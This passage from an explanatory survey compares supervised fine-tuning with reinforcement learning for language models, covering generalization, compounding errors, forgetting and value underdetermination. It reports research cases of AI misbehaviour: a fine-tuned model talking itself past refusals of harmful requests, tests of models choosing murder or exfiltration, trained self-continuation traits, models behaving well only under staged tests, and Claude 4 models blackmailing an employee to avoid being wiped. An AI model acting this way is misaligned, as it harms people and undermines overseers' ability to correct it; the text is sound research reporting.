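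The RL models wrote out their reasoning, so RL is better compared with SFT on reasoning than with SFT on bare answers. With fixed instructions for both, SFT beat RL on the new card values and roughly matched it on two of the three sets of Sokoban commands, but it did worse with mixed symbols. Much of the advantage that researchers attribute to RL may come from writing out the reasoning.

The RL models in this study were not especially strong baselines, though. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, and RL on Sokoban rewarded the models for choosing the same move as the search program, which makes it a form of imitation. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

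### Stopping during the dip

Longer training made results worse when the demonstrations had fixed instructions and no reasoning, but it can improve results when the demonstrations contain long reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, each with a long chain of thought, and a program discarded those with wrong answers.

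They first trained for a single pass, as they say Huan and colleagues had done, and got a similar result. The model improved greatly at mathematics and a little at other reasoning, but became worse at following instructions. They then trained for eight passes. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Test | Base model | After 20 updates | After one pass (80) | After eight passes (640) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
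| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Obeying explicit constraints (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

The scores fell sharply and then recovered, and all of them ended above the base model's. Someone who stopped training after one pass would conclude that SFT on mathematics damages instruction following. Ren and colleagues call such failures an artifact of too little training.

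During the dip, many replies probably ran out of room before reaching an answer. On the science questions, the average reply grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end; the limit was 32,768. The model learned to write at length before it learned to reason to a conclusion. In one geometry problem, an early checkpoint repeatedly stated that its equation was unworkable but never tried another approach. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic error, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

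Repeating examples also helped, which is surprising if SFT mainly memorizes. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Performance declined broadly only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 passes.

Not every model recovers. Among models from other families, Granite-4.1-8B improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and never recovered. InternLM2.5-20B ended 4 points below its starting score on the same test.

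### Good solutions and able models

The kind of solutions a model trains on matters as much as how long it trains. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples. The first three paired the same mathematics problems with different solutions. One had full solutions from Qwen3-32B, one had the same solutions without the chain of thought, and one had human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. The human solutions were typically short, and some skipped steps. The fourth set used Countdown, an arithmetic game very similar to the card game, with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B.

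| Qwen3-14B trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming | Obeying constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, no reasoning | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

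Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score, including those in mathematics. A study that used only these demonstrations would wrongly conclude that SFT generalizes badly, when the model had copied poor solutions. But this isn't a fair test of expert demonstrations, because nobody asked the writers to explain their reasoning in full.

Training on Countdown gives the clearest evidence that a model can learn a procedure from demonstrations. The game requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the score on competition problems and also improved programming. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits shown in the demonstrated reasoning, such as checking a result and going back to try another approach. In the earlier card-game experiments, SFT on answers without reasoning didn't carry over even to new values for the same cards.

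A model has to be capable enough to pick up those habits. After the same training on mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 copied the length and phrases of careful reasoning but not the reasoning itself, and its MATH500 score fell from 58.9% to 56.2%. Its replies to competition problems averaged about 30,000 tokens, almost twice as many as the 14-billion-parameter model's. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space.

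The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started out much weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than 1 point.

Training on reasoning demonstrations can have unwanted effects in other domains. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests before and after training on mathematics. The share it fully answered rose from 20.0% to 53.7% when the training solutions included a chain of thought, but only to 23.3% when they did not. After training with reasoning, the model often generated justifications for helping, such as that the request might be for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles in general, including its own tendency to refuse.

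### One solution against eight attempts

RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset often has only one solution for each. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the difference in generalization comes from the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other benchmarks, in subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

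The SFT data had one correct solution per problem, taken either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model that RL had just produced. SFT on the stronger model's solutions gave an average of 34.9, barely above the starting point, and SFT on the RL model's solutions gave 38.7. Both matched RL in mathematics, so this looks like the familiar pattern in which SFT improves performance in the training subject and little else.

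Two of the 12 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for most of this difference. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. It was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. Without these two benchmarks, RL averages 44.7, SFT on the RL model's solutions 43.2, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions 41.7. RL's lead over the two SFT models shrinks from 5 and 9 points to 1.6 and 3. Failing to answer in the required format is a real failure, but it isn't evidence that a model lacks reasoning ability.

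Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT datasets. They first used about 39,000 solutions, to match the number of correct attempts in RL training, and SFT on the RL model's solutions came close to RL. They then used about 138,000, to match the total number of attempts, and 71% of these solutions had wrong answers. These are the averages on the 12 benchmarks with all 138,000 solutions.

| Training | Average |
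| --- | --- |
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all solutions from the RL model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT, half from each | 42.9 |
| SFT, all solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

With equal amounts of data, SFT did as well as RL as long as most of the solutions came from the RL model. The best mixture scored slightly higher than RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points and comes from a single training run, so the results support a tie more than a win for SFT. The gap was also small with Qwen3-8B as the base model, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

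Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong solutions helps because many of them contain correct steps. They also think larger datasets help by including rarer methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. When they trained a model without the solutions that used the rarer methods, it used those methods less often on new subjects and got fewer correct answers with them.

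They support this with a proof about a simple one-layer model, in which each question has many correct answers and the demonstrations mostly show one. SFT learns the common answer well but fails on new prompts that call for a rare one, whereas RL learns all the correct answers because it rewards them equally. The account of SFT is plausible, but the account of RL fits practice less well, because RL often makes a model's answers less varied, as Kirk and colleagues found.

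The two studies seem to disagree about repetition. Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes over a small dataset than from one pass over a large one. When Hou and colleagues held computation fixed, training on fewer solutions for more passes made the model worse. The results may differ because of how familiar the text was to each model. A base model needs repeated passes to learn long reasoning from a much stronger model. Solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model are already close to what it would write, so it learns less from a second pass than from a new solution.

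### Copying a model that learned by reinforcement

Most of these repairs rely on data from models trained with RL. The reasoning that Lin and colleagues used came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had trained with RL on the same games. The solutions in the mathematics study came from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had also trained with RL. The solutions that let SFT catch up came mainly from an RL-trained version of the model being fine-tuned. Varying the instructions was the only repair that did not rely on RL, because search programs supplied the answers.

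SFT can therefore pass on skills that generalize, which refutes the claim that its loss can teach only memorization. It's much less clear whether SFT could have produced those skills without RL. To follow the approach in Hou and colleagues' experiment, a developer would have to run RL first and then use SFT to imitate the resulting solutions, which saves effort only if those solutions are useful for training other models.

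A direct comparison by Ren and colleagues has the same weakness. Trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, SFT reached 66.0% on the 2024 AIME and RL reached at most 19.7%. But SFT had solutions from a model more than twice as large as the one being trained, while RL had only the model's own attempts and a checking program, so the gap is better evidence for the value of a good teacher than for the value of imitation.

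A narrower version of the original claim holds up well. If demonstrations give only final answers under one fixed instruction, SFT tends to produce a model that doesn't adapt when the instruction changes. This happens much less with RL from a suitable starting point. But RL sometimes needs SFT first. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, the model's output was so rambling that RL failed to improve it. RL also couldn't restore accuracy under the new rule when they started from an SFT model that had already overfitted to the old one.

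All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. For these tasks, a program can throw out bad solutions, produce thousands of good ones, and confirm that a model has followed a new rule, which no program can do for something like advice about removing a wine stain.

The rules in these games are also unusually explicit. The prompt gives the value of each card, so developers can easily vary it. Expert writing follows many rules that nobody states, such as leaving a museum's stained costume to a conservator, and developers can vary only the ones they think of. The card game also suggests that the variations would have to match the new situation closely. Without written reasoning, training on many different card values still left the model almost unable to play once the values went above 10.

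## Training on text the model did not write

Demonstrations are nearly always off-policy, and this causes two problems even when the prompts are familiar. The first is exposure bias, where one mistake can lead to more because the model was trained to continue an expert's text but not its own. The second is that training a model to reproduce text it would rarely have written can change it a great deal, which may damage abilities unrelated to the demonstrations.

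### How mistakes compound

Suppose a model gives directions one step at a time. As long as everything so far is correct, it has a 1% chance of getting the next step wrong. Over 100 steps, a model that gets back on course straight after each mistake spends about 1 step off course. A model that never recovers has only a $0.99^t$ chance of still being on course at step $t$, so the expected number of steps off course is

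$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If a model never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps roughly quadruples the expected number of errors, from about 0.5 to about 2.0.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error of an imitator can grow with the square of the length of the task. If the model makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert gets into, its expected cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

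$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The bound holds because the model has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. For the directions, the bound is 100 steps, well above the true figure of 37. A task with $T$ steps can't have more than $T$ bad ones, so the quadratic growth lasts only while mistakes are rare. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow quadratically.

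A mistake matters less if someone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the model makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps. When $u$ is small, this bound grows only in proportion to $T$. For example, if a written reply wrongly starts with "First, iron the shirt", the next sentence can easily correct it, but even an expert could do little if the reader had already ironed the shirt.

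### Asking the expert about the model's own mistakes

A small $u$ helps only if the model has learned how to recover, and ordinary demonstrations rarely teach this, because experts seldom make the model's mistakes. A driver who keeps to the lane never shows how to steer back from the shoulder. Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the model on the expert's demonstrations.
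2. Let the model act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new model on all of it, and return to step 2.

The expert can also take some of the actions during the early rounds, so that a poor first model leads to fewer situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. They prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the models has an extra cost of about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single model could achieve across all the collected situations. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

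For a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the text so far. DAgger would therefore have an expert read the model's half-finished replies and supply the next token at every position, or several hundred judgments for a 300-word reply. No developer would pay people to do that, but another language model can do it cheaply.

### Must the error grow with length?

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how good an imitator will be after training on $n$ demonstrations with the log loss, which is the loss used in SFT. Training with this loss fits the distribution of whole replies, and the quality of that fit need not depend on how long they are. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result like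 this, where the inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \leq \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could have produced, and $D_{\mathrm{H}}$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If replies are graded from 0 to 1, the trained model $\hat\pi$ has an average grade at most $D_{\mathrm{H}}$ below the expert's. With a million possible models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.06, whether the replies have 10 tokens or 10,000.

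This is consistent with the earlier bound. A model with a 1% error rate per step will still make at least one error in 63% of its 100-step replies. But Foster and colleagues' result implies that longer demonstrations should lower the error rate per step, because each one contains more examples of what the expert does.

The result assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. It also assumes that the model uses the same weights at every position, as language models do, and that longer tasks don't require a more complex model. New prompts must come from the same source as the training prompts, and the grade for a whole reply must stay within a fixed range. If every step can add to the penalty instead, the extra penalty can grow in proportion to length for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. For an expert whose choices vary, as any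 writer's do, it can still grow with the square of the length unless recovery from mistakes is possible.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 did not make the imitator noticeably worse. Their only test on anything like text was completing strings of brackets such as "([{". The imitator was a very small version of GPT-2, with the same architecture as its expert, and its error did grow with length. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer strings require a more complex network, and they found that the expert's weights grew with length, which is consistent with that explanation. The theory's prediction therefore held on this task only after allowing for the greater difficulty of longer strings.

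Rohatgi and colleagues study the more realistic case, in which no setting of the weights reproduces the expert. A small model may be imitating a much larger one, or the expert may have seen something the model can't, such as a photograph of the stained shirt. Errors can then grow with length again. If the best available model is at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, training with the log loss can produce one whose squared distance is about $\varepsilon^2 H$ for replies of $H$ tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a model that could have come within 0.01 of the expert's grade might end up 0.3 below it on replies of 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up a loss for each token, including those that methods like DAgger use, has this weakness in the worst case. Another kind of estimator avoids it but requires far too much computation to be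 practical.

Direct evidence of compounding errors in large language models is scarce. Some failures look like compounding errors, such as when the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 repeated itself until it ran out of space. It was imitating the reasoning of a much larger model, and Rohatgi and colleagues' theory predicts trouble in that situation, but Ren and colleagues did not test whether errors grew with length. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the same demonstrations, caught one of its own errors. Demonstrations with long reasoning often include false starts and corrections, so they probably teach models to recover from errors in a way that polished answers can't. That would make compounding errors less of a problem for capable reasoning models than the 2010 bound suggests.

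### What the model forgets

Training a neural network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones.

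Training less reduces forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in the old scores. In the chemistry task, SFT produced the same kind of trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

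To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task that they could repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network gave this judgment as a digit, and any digit of the right kind was correct, so it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. One set of SFT labels always used 0 for even and 1 for odd, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

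The best predictor of forgetting was how far the network had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task, measured by the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

A single curve relating forgetting to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Measures of how much the weights or the network's internal activity had changed explained between 34% and 58%. Measuring the divergence requires only prompts from the new task, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model might forget.

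The link is weaker in language models, where the curve explained 71% of the variation. The 96% quoted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes from the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. They also say they don't know why moving further on a new task should damage old abilities.

### Why RL moves the model less

The four replies to the wine question start at 50% for the dry cleaner, 30% for bleach with ammonia, 15% for the cold soak and 5% for blotting. If a checker accepts only the cold soak and blotting, many distributions would produce only accepted replies. The one closest to the starting model keeps those two replies in their original proportions, 75% cold soak and 25% blotting, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$. SFT on an expert's blotting reply leads to 100% blotting, which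 has a divergence of 3.00 and the same score.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward finds the closest solution. Real networks don't meet those conditions. Ordinary gradient steps favor whichever good reply is already likelier, so RL would probably drift toward recommending the cold soak every time. Even then, the divergence would be only 1.90. (The proof uses the KL divergence in the other direction, with the trained model first, which predicted forgetting in the digit task nearly as well.)

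RL itself may therefore not be what prevents forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network in the digit task using SFT with labels from the closest correct distribution, it forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that a model generalizes better from the solutions of a close relative than from those of a stronger model, though with one solution per problem, a 70/30 mixture of the two did best.

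Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it uses incorrect answers as well as correct ones. They compared four kinds of training on the chemistry questions: GRPO, which uses the model's own correct and incorrect answers; a simpler method that uses only its own correct ones; SFT on another model's correct answers; and SimPO, a relative of DPO, on correct and incorrect answers written by other models. Models trained on their own answers forgot little, while those trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. Including incorrect answers doesn't seem to protect a model from forgetting if the answers aren't its own.

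### How fresh the model's own text has to be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for RL in two families of models. They trained each model on one of three tasks and tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT demonstrations. In the table, the first number is the change in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points, and the second is the average change on the others.

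| Model and training | Obeying constraints (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic game (Countdown) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Losses of 30 points or more are very large for two passes over a dataset, and a high learning rate partly explains them. In a test with SFT on the model's own answers, cutting the rate to a tenth reduced the forgetting, but the model never became as good at the new task as it did at the higher rate, even after ten passes.

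RL forgets less than SFT in these results, which contradicts a common intuition about the two directions of KL divergence. SFT spreads probability over everything in the demonstrations, while RL tends to settle on a few good replies, so RL might be expected to abandon old behavior more readily. Chen and colleagues explored this with bell curves in place of language models. When a single curve had to stretch from an old task to a new one, SFT forgot slightly less. When there were two curves, one already covering the old task, RL moved the other onto the new task and left the first almost untouched, while SFT took probability away from the old task to cover the new one. A language model surely resembles the second case more, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation offers only an intuition for the result.

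They then ruled out other explanations. Models trained with RL forgot about as little without a KL penalty as with one, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. The likely cause is therefore that RL trains on the model's own text.

However, a model can still forget a lot if it writes its training data only once, before training. Chen and colleagues found this when they used SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of every pass, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

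KL divergence alone does not easily explain this damage. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, a model's own correct answers follow the one closest to the original model, so training on them should do little damage. The damage probably occurs because a dataset contains only a few samples from that distribution, and SFT at a high learning rate pulls the model toward those particular answers. Fresh samples would prevent this. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so it seems to be a useful but imperfect warning sign.

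### The same content from two writers

Text from another model differs from the student's own in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate the two. They started with answers that GPT-4.1 had written to express a trait, either concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep operating. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite each answer to make the reasons for the trait more explicit, then fine-tuned the student on one set of rewrites or the other. They call text from another model "off-model" rather than "off-policy" because the student's rewrites are also off-policy in the strict sense.

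Before training, the student model answered about 73% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After training on its own rewrites it scored 67% to 69%, and after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 it scored 57% to 60%. None of the training data was about science. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered the score no more than the student's own rewrites did. The score fell further when the student assigned the text a lower probability, so the teacher's ability doesn't seem to be the problem.

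The student's own rewrites taught both traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's. On a five-point scale of concern for animals, training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites also produced a lower score than training on GPT-4.1's, 1.65 compared with 2.03. GPT-4.1 may have written about animals more forcefully, in which case the content was not quite the same. The damage was also narrower than the GPQA scores suggest. A general knowledge test showed no clear difference between the writers, and training lowered mathematics scores by about the same amount whoever had written the text.

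### Mixing in the model's own answers

A developer who needs another model's demonstrations can limit the damage with replay, which means adding examples of what the model could already do:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with the new behavior.
2. Have the model answer them before any fine-tuning.
3. Shuffle these answers together with the demonstrations.
4. Run SFT on the mixture.

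Replay works much like a KL penalty. If the replies come from the starting model $\pi_0$, lowering the SFT loss on them lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the same divergence that predicted forgetting, but measured on the ordinary prompts. Replay therefore has little effect at first and pushes the model back toward $\pi_0$ more strongly as it moves away.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested replay on Qwen3-32B with the written philosophy, which concerns impermanence. They used 9,963 answers by Claude Opus and 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to everyday prompts. To measure whether the model had adopted the philosophy, they counted how often it chose murder or exfiltration (moving protected material out of a system) in simulated scenarios designed to elicit these actions. All figures are percentages.

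| Training data | GPQA | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Opus's philosophy answers | 48 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own philosophy answers | 61 | 12 |
| Opus's answers, then Qwen's everyday answers | 71 | 41 |
| Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's everyday answers | 69 | 4 |

Mixing everyday answers into the training data recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and kept most of the new behavior. Training on the same answers afterward also recovered accuracy, but the model returned to its old behavior, which shows that a model can lose its alignment training as easily as its scientific knowledge. The second result comes from a separate run, so the exact difference between the two methods may be off, but it is very large.

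The model has to write the everyday answers itself. In one run, de la Fuente and Conmy had Claude Sonnet answer the same prompts instead, and accuracy on GPQA was 39%, compared with 72% for Qwen's answers. They also left out the 5% of tokens in Opus's answers to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability. This raised accuracy from about 48% to 63%, with harmful actions at 4%, so a small share of the tokens seems to cause much of the drop in accuracy.

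Much of the drop in accuracy came from questions that the model never finished. In one run, the model trained only on Opus's answers gave a final answer to about 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% before training and 96% with replay. A longer limit would not have helped, because the unfinished answers were not close to a conclusion. The cause may be compounding errors, in which the model starts reasoning in a style it can't keep up. Unfinished answers don't explain the whole drop, since the model also did worse than the original on questions it did finish.

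Developers can also penalize drift directly. Kaplan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each added a KL penalty to SFT, and both penalties preserved accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' games, a light constraint of this kind helped the models follow new instructions, but less than varying the instructions did, and it made them slightly worse at the original task.

### Distillation on the student's own text

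On-policy distillation is a form of DAgger in which a stronger language model takes the place of the expert:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the reply and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at those positions.
4. The student writes new replies and the process repeats.

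Averaged over the student's replies, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. SFT on the teacher's replies reduces the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)$. If the student writes "First, iron the shirt", the teacher can now give a high probability to "only once the stain is gone", and the student learns how to recover from a mistake it really makes. It also gets a signal at every token, whereas RL with a checker gives one mark for the whole reply.

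On-policy distillation addresses both problems in principle, since the student trains on its own text, which is always fresh. However, Shenfeld and colleagues trained with rewards rather than a teacher's probabilities, as did Chen and colleagues, so their results support it only indirectly. The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide on text that it would never have written. The worst-case growth of errors proved by Rohatgi and colleagues applies here too.

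Self-distillation needs no stronger model. The teacher is the same model with some advantage, such as written guidelines in its prompt or a program that discards its wrong answers, and the student learns to do as well without that help. Chen and colleagues' SFT on freshly written correct answers is one example, and training Qwen on its own philosophy answers is another. With the usual compromise, Qwen kept more of its science than it did when trained on Opus's answers, but learned less of the philosophy. Mixing Opus's answers with everyday replay did better on both.

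Like filtering, all training on the model's own text can't encourage a reply that the model never produces. For tasks like the letter puzzles, the first examples have to come from another source, and the developer has to accept some forgetting or use replay to limit it.

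## Values and safety in situations the demonstrations did not cover

A model can keep all its abilities and still do the wrong thing in a new situation, because it learned a different lesson from the one its developers intended. Suppose a laundry service fine-tunes a model on cases where its earlier advice ruined a shirt. In every case the customer has already seen the damage, and the expert's reply admits the mistake. A model could match these replies by being honest about its mistakes, or by admitting only the mistakes that customers notice. These two behaviors differ only when a customer asks about a shirt whose damage nobody can see yet.

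### The underdetermination argument

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when other theories fit the evidence equally well. In the same way, demonstrations can underdetermine a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to act across many situations. The argument has three premises:

1. Demonstrations cover only some of the situations in which people will use the model.
2. Several dispositions would produce the demonstrated replies in all of those situations, but different replies elsewhere.
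3. The SFT loss depends only on how probable the model makes the demonstrated replies, so it is equally low for all of these dispositions.

A low loss therefore doesn't show which disposition the model has learned, and neither does a good score on new prompts of the same kind.

Probability theory offers a way to picture this. Let $A$ be honesty about mistakes, $B$ the habit of admitting only visible ones, and $D$ the demonstrations. Then

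$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both dispositions would produce the same replies, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the demonstrations don't change the odds set by pretraining. Suppose the expert also explains why customers deserve to know about damage, and that an honest writer is twice as likely to give this explanation as one who admits only visible mistakes. Ten such replies multiply the odds in favor of honesty by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Gradient descent doesn't apply this formula, and a model could learn to recite the explanation without acting on it. Still, the formula suggests that stated reasons can provide information that the demonstrated actions don't.

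The argument applies to all learning from a limited number of examples, yet models often do learn the intended lesson. They can do so because pretraining makes some dispositions much more likely than others. Demonstrations can therefore succeed, but their success depends partly on which dispositions pretraining has made likely.

Developers can also add demonstrations that separate the candidates, such as one in which the model reports invisible damage. Lin and colleagues did this when they varied the Sokoban commands. But some of these situations are hard to stage, because developers can't safely give a model a real chance to escape supervision, and a model that recognizes a staged chance might behave well only when it knows the chance is staged.

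Preference labels and rewards also cover only the situations that come up in training, so they leave behavior in other situations underdetermined. This limitation alone is therefore no reason to prefer them to demonstrations.

### One model, two policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on demonstrations of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After SFT, the model answered as each character about half the time.

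Next they ran RL on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. RL under label B had the opposite effect. The model could answer the questions correctly throughout, and training only changed which policy it used.

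Another version of the experiment used years as labels. Training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve performance on 2027 tasks. If a model distinguished situations this way, developers could keep adding training data without improving its performance on the next year's tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze an idealized version of the process, in which training can change only how often the model uses each policy. Policies that earn less than the highest reward disappear. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was most common at the start becomes more common relative to the others. Training can therefore strengthen a tendency that the training tasks did not reward over the alternatives. Because the researchers planted both policies, the experiment shows that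 such failures can happen but does not show how common they are.

### Teaching Claude Why

The most detailed evidence on a real assistant comes from Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

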